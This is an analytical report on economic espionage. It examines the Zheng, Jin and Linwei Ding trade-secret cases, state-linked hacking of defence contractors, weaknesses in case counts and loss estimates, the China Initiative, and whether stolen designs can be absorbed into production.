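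In March 2022 the jury convicted Zheng of conspiring to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four counts and could not agree on seven others. Conspiracy is easier to prove in one respect, because prosecutors had to show that Zheng believed he was taking trade secrets, but not that the files were in fact trade secrets. The judge sentenced him to 24 months, well below the 63 to 78 months that the sentencing guidelines recommended.

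On appeal, Zheng argued that economic espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. He had some support, because senators managing the bill in 1996 had written that prosecutors should not use the offence against foreign corporations without evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". The Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected the argument in August 2024. The statute mentions a foreign government only as the party that the thief intends or knows will benefit. Nardini, who wrote the opinion, said that "a volunteer spy is just as guilty" as one whom a government recruited. He read the senators' remark as a warning against prosecuting companies with no link to a government, and in any case as advice to prosecutors rather than a limit on the law.

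The court also read "benefit" broadly, to include strategic, tactical and reputational benefits as well as economic ones. A thief who wants to enrich himself can also intend to help a government. The judges thought a jury could reasonably find that Zheng meant to help the Chinese government itself, by making turbine parts that its plans called for, and also that he meant to help an instrumentality. They considered his own two companies possible instrumentalities because local governments had arguably sponsored them.

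That last step stretches the law quite far. The court relied partly on Cheng Chen, a political scientist who testified that the line between public and private bodies in China is "a very blurred one". If a blurred line, some local funding and a business plan that quotes national policy make a company an arm of the state, then a great many Chinese technology start-ups qualify. The court didn't have to go that far to uphold the conviction, since a public university or a state-owned research institute fits the definition much better.

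### Hanjuan Jin's split verdict

Hanjuan Jin's case shows that a recipient's closeness to the state may not be enough to prove state support. Jin was a software engineer at Motorola who had also worked for a Chinese company that developed telecommunications for the Chinese military. In February 2007, customs officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport stopped her with a one-way ticket to Beijing and more than 1,000 Motorola documents. She said she wanted the documents to refresh her technical knowledge.

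Jin chose a trial without a jury. In February 2012 Judge Rubén Castillo convicted her on three counts of stealing trade secrets and acquitted her on three counts of economic espionage. Prosecutors had proved the theft, but had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that she intended or knew it would benefit the Chinese government. She received four years in prison, and an appeals court upheld her conviction in 2013.

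A military supplier is a more obvious channel to a government than Zheng's small seal companies were. But Castillo had to be convinced himself, while the judges in Zheng's appeal had to decide only whether any reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, viewing the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution. The two outcomes are therefore compatible even if the evidence of intent was about equally strong in both cases.

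### Linwei Ding's files and his company

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 until the spring of 2023, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages, presumably counting only those that held the trade secrets.

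The documents described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models: its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, its systems built from graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card that moves data between them. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking any model's weights. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and reduce its dependence on Nvidia. A company with these files would still have needed chips, a data centre and engineers who could build the system.

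Ding was looking for all of those. In June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and attended the company's meetings with investors there. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, with himself as chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

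His dealings with the Chinese state began later, in late 2023, when he applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai and wrote that he would help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". According to an internal memo, his company was marketing its services to public universities and city governments. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer.

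Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven categories of trade secret, charging him with both theft and economic espionage for each. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* quoted his talent-plan application and said such programmes pay researchers to transmit knowledge to China.

At the trial in San Francisco, the former Google engineer's lawyer argued that the documents were not trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The jurors rejected that argument and found him guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic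 espionage involving AI.

### The timing of Ding's intent

The presiding judge, Vince Chhabria, had doubted the espionage charges before the trial. He agreed with the Second Circuit that the law requires no state sponsorship, and he held that prosecutors need not show that Ding disclosed the secrets to anyone. The memo about public universities and city governments was enough for the charges to go ahead. But he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, rather than himself through an opportunity the government offered. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, he insisted that prosecutors prove a benefit to the government, and that a benefit to China as a country would not be enough. This matters because a patriotic business plan, though evidence of a benefit to the country, may not be evidence of a benefit to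 the government.

After the verdict, Chhabria focused on whether Ding already had the required intent when he took the secrets. A theft is complete once the thief has taken the secret, and the intent that makes it economic espionage has to exist when he takes it. Ding finished uploading in April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June 2026, the judge said he found it "very hard" to infer from Ding's conduct in autumn 2023 that the intent already existed in April, Courthouse News reported.

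Prosecutor Casey Boome answered that a jury could infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct, because in late 2023 he carried out a plan he might have conceived as early as May 2022. Another prosecutor, Molly Priedeman, argued that the uploads and the December download were one continuing crime involving the same secrets and the same goal. If she was right, Ding would still have formed the intent before the crime ended, even if he formed it only in the autumn.

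Both answers have some merit, since people often form plans before they write them down, and copying a stolen file again can be a crime in itself. But Chhabria didn't think prosecutors had told the jury that the December download was a theft. They had presented the uploads as the theft and the events of late 2023 as evidence of motive. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences".

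The judge upheld the theft counts on 29 June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he said nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding planned to give officials any secrets. He said that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

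That sentence suggests that Fondo's few extra sentences might not have saved the charges, even if the jury had treated the December download as the theft. Chhabria seems to have thought that wanting to sell to a government differs from wanting to benefit it. This part of his reasoning is more debatable, because a customer usually benefits from what it buys. A state body that acquired an AI supercomputer based on Google's designs would have gained a good deal. The Justice Department said the trial evidence showed that Ding intended to help two state-controlled entities, one with such a computer and the other with custom machine-learning chips.

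The order also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Someone who copies files haphazardly may well not yet know what he will do with them. But a clumsy thief can have a clear purpose, so the disorder is useful evidence mainly when no document from the time records a purpose.

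| | Zheng | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a talent programme | Selected in 2012 | Applied in late 2023 |
| First evidence of a wish to work with state bodies | March 2016, messages about local officials | September 2023, by the judge's account |
| Period in which he took the files | June 2017 to July 2018 | May 2022 to April 2023 |
| Espionage charge in dispute | One count of conspiracy | Seven counts of the offence itself |
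| Ruling | Conviction upheld, August 2024 | Acquittal, August 2026 |

Zheng was seeking help from Chinese officials more than a year before the first theft in evidence, so a jury did not have to infer his earlier intent from later conduct. He also had a partner to conspire with. The two courts agreed that a government need not take part, and both asked what a reasonable jury could find. They seem to differ over how much a business plan that follows government policy can prove. The Second Circuit treated such a plan as one of several signs of intent to help the state, while Chhabria took it to show that the defendant wanted public money.

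### Ding's sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the seven thefts, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine, which Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) reports as $25,000. Either amount is well below the $250,000 maximum for each count.

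Ding has appealed against his theft convictions, and the Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage verdicts. American prosecutors normally can't appeal against an acquittal, because the Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offence. They can here because the jury had already found Ding guilty. If the Ninth Circuit disagrees with Chhabria, it can restore the verdicts without another trial. It could also settle whether intending to sell to a government counts as intending to benefit it.

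On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had first used in February. One was Zhisuan, and another was the company behind MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. The other three were two venture capital funds that MiraclePlus manages and a business that one of the funds owns, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

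For each of those three, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the US Treasury's official notice, lists five measures, the minimum under the Act. They freeze the entity's property in the United States and restrict its loans, currency dealings, bank transfers and American investment. The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from theft on or after 5 January 2023, the day the Act became law. Most of Ding's uploading period fell before that date, so the accusation must rest on the last few months of uploads, the December download or Zhisuan's later benefit.

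The sanctions do not depend on the espionage counts. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a specialist site's summary of the designations, mentions only the seven theft convictions and a benefit to Ding and China-based technology companies. The department sanctioned MiraclePlus for its financial or other support, and the other three for their ties to MiraclePlus.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the ministry expressed "firm opposition", told Washington to correct its "erroneous practice" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". The government was clearly defending accused companies, but this doesn't show that the original theft was a state operation, since the ministry would probably have objected to sanctions on any Chinese start-up.

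### From state support to state direction

People who call a theft state-directed because the recipient had state support are relying on a longer argument, which they seldom spell out:

1. The company that received or was meant to receive the secret had support from a government.
2. The government wanted the technology in question.
3. A government that wants a technology and supports a company working on it will ask for theft.
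4. The thief acted on that request.

Investigators can usually document the first premise from share registers, grant applications and messages. The second is often true, but it would apply to almost anything valuable stolen from an advanced engineering company. China's plans for 2016 to 2020 gave priority to aircraft engines, gas turbines, computing, cyber security, and deep-sea and space exploration.

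The argument fails at the third premise. A government that wants a technology can pay for legitimate research, buy a licence or recruit engineers for their skill. It can also reward results and avoid asking where they came from. Such a policy might encourage a lot of theft without anyone ordering it, and that explanation fits most of the known cases at least as well as state direction does.

State support is also too common to be a good test. Suppose, purely for illustration, that governments direct one theft in five, that every recipient in a directed theft has state support, and that 90 per cent of recipients in other thefts have it too. On learning that a recipient has support, an investigator should put the probability of direction at

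$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.22,$$

which is hardly more than the 0.20 he started with. Evidence for the fourth premise would move the estimate much further. A request for named documents, a payment tied to their delivery or an intelligence officer at the meeting is rare in an ordinary commercial theft. Xu's case had an intelligence officer who asked for particular information. Ding's trial produced nothing comparable.

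American officials tend to reply that the distinction between company and state is artificial in China. Chen testified at Zheng's trial that there is no clear boundary between party and state, and that the government watches large technology companies closely. Informal influence should therefore be taken seriously, because officials may be able to get what they want from a company the state doesn't own. The absence of a written order is also weaker evidence that the state was not involved. But the ability to influence a company is not evidence that anyone used that influence to order a particular theft.

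Officials have described Ding's theft inconsistently. After the jury's verdict, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said Ding had stolen secrets "on behalf of China's government", while John Eisenberg, head of the Justice Department's national security division, referred more cautiously to "government-aligned ventures". By October the State Department was saying that Ding had stolen for his own benefit and that of Chinese companies, which is what the surviving convictions support. The Justice Department's appeal could revive the claim that he intended to benefit the state. Even if the appeal succeeds completely, it would not show that China directed the theft, because the offence doesn't require proof of state direction.

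Defence lawyers have argued that following a government's priorities is ordinary business. Zheng's lawyers said he meant at most to profit from projects that matched China's policies, and Ding's lawyers made a similar case. This argument works against a claim that the government directed the defendant. It is weaker against the charge itself, because a person can seek a subsidy for his own benefit and still know that the subsidised work will help the government paying for it.

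China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI comes from long investment in basic research and has "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets. Much of China's AI research is certainly its own, but the ministry's claim concerns how much theft contributed, and doesn't address whether officials knew of particular thefts or rewarded the people who committed them. The ministry was also speaking only of AI. A similar denial about memory chips would be hard to reconcile with the South Korean judgments on how Samsung's technology reached CXMT.

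## How much state-linked espionage there is against defence contractors

Intrusions at defence contractors are better evidence of how often governments steal know-how than court verdicts are, since few hackers ever face trial. Contractors design weapons that other governments want to copy or defeat, and American contractors have to notify the Pentagon of certain hacking incidents that an ordinary company might keep quiet. Investigators attribute most of the intrusions below to a military unit or an intelligence service, which is what "state-linked" means here, though they have seldom had to prove it in court.

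### Attempts, victims and gigabytes

Suppose a hacking group sends 1,000 emails to ten contractors, breaks into two of them, returns to one a year later and copies 50 gigabytes of files in all. One analyst could report 1,000 attempts, another three intrusions and a third two victims. Prosecutors would have nothing to report, because the hackers live abroad, and nobody would know what the files were worth. Each analyst would be right, but it would be meaningless to compare this group's 1,000 attempts with another group's two victims.

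The volume of data stolen is an especially poor measure. The notebook of Samsung settings that went to CXMT had twelve pages, which would be a few kilobytes of text, but it was probably worth more than most thefts that make headlines for their size.

### What investigators found in contractors' networks

Mandiant, an American company that investigates break-ins for other firms, published the first detailed count. Its *APT1* (2013) describes a group of hackers who had broken into at least 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. The group usually sent an employee an email with a link or attachment that installed a program that let the group control the computer remotely. It then returned over months or years to steal blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results and executives' email. The hackers kept their access for an average of 356 days among the 91 victims for which Mandiant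 could date both the start and the end of the intrusion.

Mandiant concluded that the hackers belonged to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, in Shanghai. It watched them log in to their own servers 1,905 times, and more than 97 per cent of the time they used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. They could have faked the language setting, but it would have been strange to keep doing so for two years. The only other possibility Mandiant acknowledged was that a secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates, which it called unlikely. In May 2014 an American grand jury indicted five officers of the unit, none of whom has stood trial.

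The 141 victims are a minimum, because Mandiant saw only part of what the group did, and the group was one of more than 20 that it traced to China. The number of new victims rose each year, but Mandiant warned that this might reflect its own growth as a company and not more hacking. Of the 141 victims, 115 were in the United States. Mandiant linked this to the unit's English-speaking staff, but an American investigator probably hears from American victims first. Not all the victims were contractors. Aerospace was among the hardest-hit industries, but the group also broke into law firms, chemical companies and food producers.

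Mandiant had no direct evidence of who received the data, but it described one company whose executives' email the hackers read for two and a half years. During that time, China reportedly negotiated a double-digit price cut with the company. Mandiant accepted that this may have been a coincidence, and a company's negotiating position isn't know-how.

A confidential version of a 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, listed more than two dozen weapon systems whose designs hackers had compromised, including the Patriot and THAAD missile defences, the Navy's Aegis system and the F-35 fighter. The board didn't accuse China, but senior military and industry officials did in a Washington Post story that the Star Tribune carried. *Major U.S. Weapons Compromised By Chinese Hackers, Report Warns* (Martinez, Meek and colleagues, 2013) quoted an official who confirmed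 the list and said that the hackers had got in through the networks of private defence companies, but that it was unclear how far they had got.

That uncertainty matters a lot, because a design can count as compromised whether the hackers took one supplier's drawings of a bracket or the plans for most of the aircraft. The Pentagon's spokesman said it was "incorrect" to suggest the intrusions had eroded America's technological edge, but he could hardly have said anything else in public. The officials who leaked the list presumably wanted more money or attention for cyber defence. The list is good evidence that the intrusions reached the most important weapons programmes, but it is hard to judge from it how much anyone lost.

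The case of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, is firmer because he pleaded guilty. In March 2016 he admitted to a nearly six-year conspiracy that took data from Boeing and other contractors. According to Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, two hackers working under Su's direction stole some 630,000 files on the C-17 military transport aircraft. The Washington Times (2016), citing court documents, put their size at 65 gigabytes. Su knew the aviation business, so he could tell the hackers which people and companies to target and which files to take. He received 46 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* describes a conspiracy that involved Chinese military officers, which makes this one of the few contractor intrusions where a guilty plea supports the link to a state.

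In January and February 2018, hackers took 614 gigabytes from a company that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. The files included plans for Sea Dragon, a project to give American submarines a supersonic anti-ship missile by 2020. The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare* attributed the theft to Chinese government hackers, citing American officials who did not name the contractor. The company had kept this highly sensitive material on an unclassified network, according to Defense News (2018). Whoever stored the files there may have thought each one harmless, but so many files together can reveal much more than any single one.

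Measured in gigabytes, the Navy theft was more than nine times as large as the C-17 theft, and Mandiant saw one victim lose 6.5 terabytes in ten months, a hundred times as much. None of this is a guide to value. The C-17 files average about 100 kilobytes each, the size of a short document, and a folder of test videos can easily outweigh all the drawings of an aircraft. (Whether anybody built anything from these designs is a separate matter.)

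### What contractors report

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees American companies cleared to handle classified material and collects their reports of suspicious contacts. In figures DCSA (2026) released on 28 January, the most common method was sending the company a résumé, which made up 28 per cent of reported attempts. Another 21 per cent were approaches to experts, for example with offers of paid consulting, and 16 per cent came through partners, suppliers and other business dealings. People and organisations from East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43 per cent of the incidents.

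These figures cover attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and only those that somebody noticed. A résumé is counted because an employee thought it looked suspicious, so some of the senders surely just wanted a job. Reports of this kind will always favour visible methods, because a personnel department sees every résumé that arrives, while a competent hacker tries to stay hidden. This bias weakens the evidence for a senior agency official's conclusion that "the threat has evolved" away from purely technical attacks, though the official may be right. Percentages also can't show whether the total went up or down.

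The agency has few ways of finding what companies miss. In April 2026 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that DCSA conducts less than 40 per cent of its required inspections of contractors' facilities. DCSA carried out just over 4,600 security reviews in the 2025 fiscal year, so if those reviews are the required inspections, it should have done more than 11,500. It recorded over 800 security violations that year. A violation can be as minor as a document in the wrong cabinet, so this isn't a count of thefts either, and it leaves out anything inspectors might have found at the sites they didn't visit.

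Google's threat intelligence group, which absorbed Mandiant after Google bought the company in 2022, published its own survey of the defence industry in February 2026. It described a "constant, multi-vector siege", according to The Hacker News (2026). Google sells security services, so it has an interest in emphasising the threat, but it also investigates many attacks, and it named the groups and their methods in some detail. The report catalogued campaigns but didn't count successful thefts. Kovacs, writing for SecurityWeek, reported that China-linked espionage was the largest category by volume. Chinese groups often got in through devices at the edge of a company's network, such as routers, which ordinary security software doesn't monitor. They also sent their traffic through hijacked home and office equipment, so that it looked local and was harder to trace.

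### Russia and North Korea

Much of the Russian activity in Google's survey sought an immediate military advantage rather than technology to copy. The hackers targeted Ukrainian drone operators, soldiers' messaging accounts and battlefield management software. In February 2022 the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Russian state-sponsored hackers had also regularly targeted cleared American defence contractors for at least two years, and had obtained unclassified but sensitive material, including export-controlled technology. The agencies did not say how many companies were involved.

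North Korean hackers often pose as recruiters. In a campaign known as Operation Dream Job, the Lazarus group offers engineers at aerospace and defence firms attractive jobs, then sends them an infected document or program as part of the application. Iranian groups have adopted nearly the same method. IBTimes UK's *North Korea's Lazarus Uses Quantum-Resistant Encryption To Hide Zero-Day Attacks* (August 2026) reported a more technical campaign against defence and aviation firms, in which Lazarus exploited a flaw in Windows before Microsoft had patched it. The hackers hid their traffic using compromised servers and encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers.

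Another North Korean group, Andariel, has targeted South Korean semiconductor companies along with defence and car manufacturers, according to The Hacker News. North Korea has no advanced chip industry that could use stolen process recipes, so it may have wanted parts for weapons, money or access to the manufacturers' customers, though we can't tell which from the targeting alone.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

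Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant looks for zero-days, flaws in a program that its maker doesn't know about, and writes exploits, code that uses those flaws to break in. It sells these tools to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Between 2022 and 2025 Williams stole eight components of the tools and sold them to Operation Zero, which openly advertises the Russian government as a customer.

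The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts that gave Williams a payment for each sale and further payments for technical support. In October 2024 Trenchant learned from the FBI that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, and it put Williams in charge of overseeing its internal investigation. Zero Day, a news site about hacking, reports that the investigation led to the dismissal of one of his subordinates, and that Williams kept stealing code while he was meeting federal agents about the case. Trenchant specialises in breaking into computers and still missed its own manager's thefts for more than two years, so it's hard to have much faith in other companies' assurances that they have lost nothing.

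The case also shows how imprecise a loss figure can be, even after a guilty plea. Williams's contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he forfeited $1.3 million. The Justice Department announced that he had admitted causing a loss of $35 million. That figure came from his estimate, in an FBI interview, of what two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, the companies gave the court sealed documents about their losses, and the judge ordered $10 million.

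Prosecutors charged Williams with trade secret theft, not economic espionage. His lawyer argued that there was no evidence he "knew or intended" that Operation Zero would resell the tools to Russia's government or any other. It is a little hard to believe that he didn't know, given how the broker advertised, but knowing who a broker's customers are may not amount to intending to help them. The case is therefore state-linked in that a government was a likely customer. The US Treasury alleges that Operation Zero resold stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, but the Treasury has not had to prove this in court.

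### Western states' own collection

Western governments bought Trenchant's products to spy with. How much of their spying targets companies is mostly secret, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had monitored Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported from the same documents that the NSA had also broken into the network of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, and obtained source code for some of its products. The NSA wanted to learn about Huawei's ties to the Chinese army and to exploit its equipment to spy on the people who used it.

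James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said in September 2013 that American agencies do not steal trade secrets for American companies or give those companies intelligence to help them compete. Nothing in the published Snowden documents shows Huawei's code going to a rival manufacturer. A theft doesn't spread know-how unless a manufacturer receives what was taken, but taking source code unlawfully for a state is still industrial espionage.

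In September 2022 China's national computer virus centre accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and military research. Outsiders can check this no better than they can check most American attributions. American agencies, companies and think tanks compile most of the public lists of such operations, and few of them try to record American ones, so a low Western count in those lists is weak evidence that Western states do little of this spying.

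### Case lists and the $600 billion

CSIS lists 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to early 2023. About 46 per cent involved hacking. About 54 per cent sought commercial technology, 29 per cent sought military technology, and the rest targeted civilian agencies and politicians. The list is based on public reports and excludes smuggling cases, thefts from American firms in China, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. Its entries range from one engineer's files to hacking campaigns against dozens of companies.

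The CSIS list averages about ten cases a year. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology and was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China about every twelve hours, or about 730 a year. The figures differ mostly because CSIS lists cases once they become public, while the FBI can open an investigation on a suspicion and close it without charging anyone. The FBI's count is a good measure of its workload on China, but it can't be used to count thefts because the bureau doesn't publish how many investigations confirm one.

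The most quoted figure of all is a yearly American loss of between $225 billion and $600 billion. It comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private panel led by two former officials, which published it in 2017. The commission added up three kinds of loss:

| Loss | How the commission estimated it | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit goods | One in five fakes replaces a genuine sale, out of $143 billion to $203 billion of fakes | $29 billion | $41 billion |
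| Pirated software | 0.1 per cent of an $18 trillion economy | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Stolen trade secrets | 1 to 3 per cent of the same economy | $180 billion | $540 billion |
| Total | | $227 billion | $599 billion |

Trade secrets make up four fifths of the low total and nine tenths of the high one, so both totals depend mostly on the 1 to 3 per cent range. That range came from a 2014 study by CREATe.org, a non-profit group, and the accounting firm PwC. Rather than count thefts, they looked at estimates of what other illicit activities, such as tax evasion and corruption, cost as a share of the economy, and assumed that trade secret theft would cost about the same. The assumption may be right, but the scale of tax evasion is not evidence for it. It would take 18,000 thefts a year at $10 million each, the sum in the Williams judgment, to reach even the low figure for trade secrets.

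Any such sum is also hard to estimate because a company that loses a secret to a rival still has the secret, and its lost sales depend on whether the rival manages to use it. If the rival can't get a stolen recipe to work, the theft costs the owner little beyond legal fees.

None of the three rows is specific to a foreign government. They include counterfeit goods such as handbags, and secrets that one American company takes from another. The range is therefore not a sound estimate of the cost of Chinese espionage, although politicians have repeated it as one since the FBI used it in a 2019 brochure on the risk that China poses to American companies.

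### Missing thefts and selective enforcement

Case counts understate the total number of thefts because they leave out those that nobody detected or reported. If investigators concentrate on one country, the counts also overstate that country's share, because investigators will find more of its thefts than of other countries'.

Suppose that agents of two countries each steal 100 secrets in a year. Investigators spend most of their time on country A and discover 40 of its thefts, but only 10 of country B's. The record will then contain 50 of the 200 thefts, and 80 per cent of those will be A's, although A committed only half of the total. The record therefore misses most of the espionage and also exaggerates A's share. People on opposite sides of the argument about China often make these two points, but both can be true.

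On 1 November 2018, the day it unsealed the charges against UMC and Jinhua, the US Justice Department announced the China Initiative, a programme to prioritise cases of trade secret theft and related crimes that benefited China. The department said at the time that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of all trade secret cases had some connection to China. Both figures cover only what prosecutors charged, so they depend on where investigators had looked.

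They had been looking harder for some time. Andrew Chongseh Kim, a law professor, studied Economic Espionage Act cases up to 2015, judging defendants' ethnicity from their names. He found that people of Chinese heritage made up 17 per cent of those charged before 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. Theft for China may well have grown over that period, and Mandiant's data on victims suggest that hacking did. But a shift in priorities would also produce a threefold rise, and the two can't be separated using the court records.

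The initiative's cases strayed far from espionage. The department never published a definition of which cases belonged in it, so *MIT Technology Review* compiled its own list in 2021. The list had 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned research integrity, and mostly involved academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, partly because many were in China and out of reach.

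Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, became the best-known of the academics. FBI agents first suspected him of spying, but prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements over his ties to a Beijing university while he worked on NASA-funded research. His first trial ended with a hung jury in June 2021, and the judge acquitted him on every charge that September. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reproduces the order. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen, an MIT professor whom they had also accused of hiding Chinese connections.

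The department closed the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said he had found no racial bias in the cases, but that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias. Critics thought the harm went beyond perception, because Hu had lost his job and more than a year of his life to a case that involved no stolen secret.

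The same programme also produced UMC's guilty plea and the case against Xiaoqing Zheng, so its failures don't show that Chinese espionage is imaginary, but they are a reason not to treat its case list as a measure of that espionage. Officials who expect most thefts to benefit China will sensibly assign most of their agents to look for such thefts, but the resulting prosecutions aren't independent proof that the officials were right. Better evidence comes from people who weren't following the department's priorities, such as the South Korean courts in the CXMT cases and, to some degree, the security firms, although these firms also tend to watch most closely for the hackers they already know.

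### What this means for chip and AI firms

Defence contractors aren't representative of chip makers and AI developers. Missile designs have few possible users besides governments, so it's unsurprising that states are behind most of the known intrusions at contractors. Ordinary competitors can profit from a process recipe or a training method, and several of the recipients in the chip cases were such competitors. Applying the contractors' state-linked share of espionage to TSMC would therefore probably overstate state involvement. The loss estimates are even less useful because they don't measure chips or AI separately.

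A capable thief can also go unnoticed for a long time at chip and AI firms. The chipmaker NXP learned that it had been hacked only because investigators were looking into an airline. Defence contractors hold government secrets, work under security rules and have an agency to inspect them, however thinly, yet Chinese hackers still took hundreds of thousands of Boeing's files. Many chip suppliers and young AI companies have fewer obligations. Listed American companies must disclose cyber incidents that would matter to investors, but the rule doesn't cover a private start-up or an engineer who walks out with a notebook.

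A firm's statement that it knows of no theft is therefore weak evidence that none took place. The small number of proven thefts from AI developers could mean either that there is little espionage or that firms are bad at detecting it, and more prosecutions wouldn't show which. Independent investigators could learn more by searching the networks of, say, fifty chip and AI companies chosen at random. If they found intruders in ten, the industry would at least have a rate with a known denominator, which none of the figures above have.

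## Whether stolen information becomes working production

Even a complete count of thefts would not show how much know-how had moved from one firm to another. A stolen process recipe is of little use until a factory makes chips with it. Absorption means turning acquired information into working production or a working model. Jinhua's suppliers left before it could show whether it was able to do this. Research on other industries has produced two findings that seem to conflict. Modern weapons are so complex that a country can steal the plans and still fail to build them, yet information from East Germany's spies made the country's industry measurably more productive.

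### Why stolen plans may not be enough

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying a foreign weapon beats inventing one only if the copier has, or can cheaply get, the laboratories, machines and skilled people needed to use the design, and if the knowledge behind it is easy to pass on. Both conditions held before the First World War. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, and Germany matched it within three to five years. The Germans had little more than a decade of experience in building warships and limited access to British know-how, but their steel and chemical industries were already excellent.

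Weapons have become far more complex since then. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. If any two parts can interfere with each other, 300 parts create about 45,000 possible problem pairs, and 300,000 parts create 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but three slightly loose screws can make a stealth aircraft visible on radar. Engineers find such faults by building, testing and adjusting, and they can't write down everything they learn.

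Even a product's original maker can lose the know-how to produce it. When the United States wanted to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, it had few records from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had left. Remaking it took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

Whoever steals a design may also lack the machines to make it. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy helped the Soviet Union learn how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to cut them. This delayed the Soviet navy until the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union bought better machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, in breach of Western export controls.

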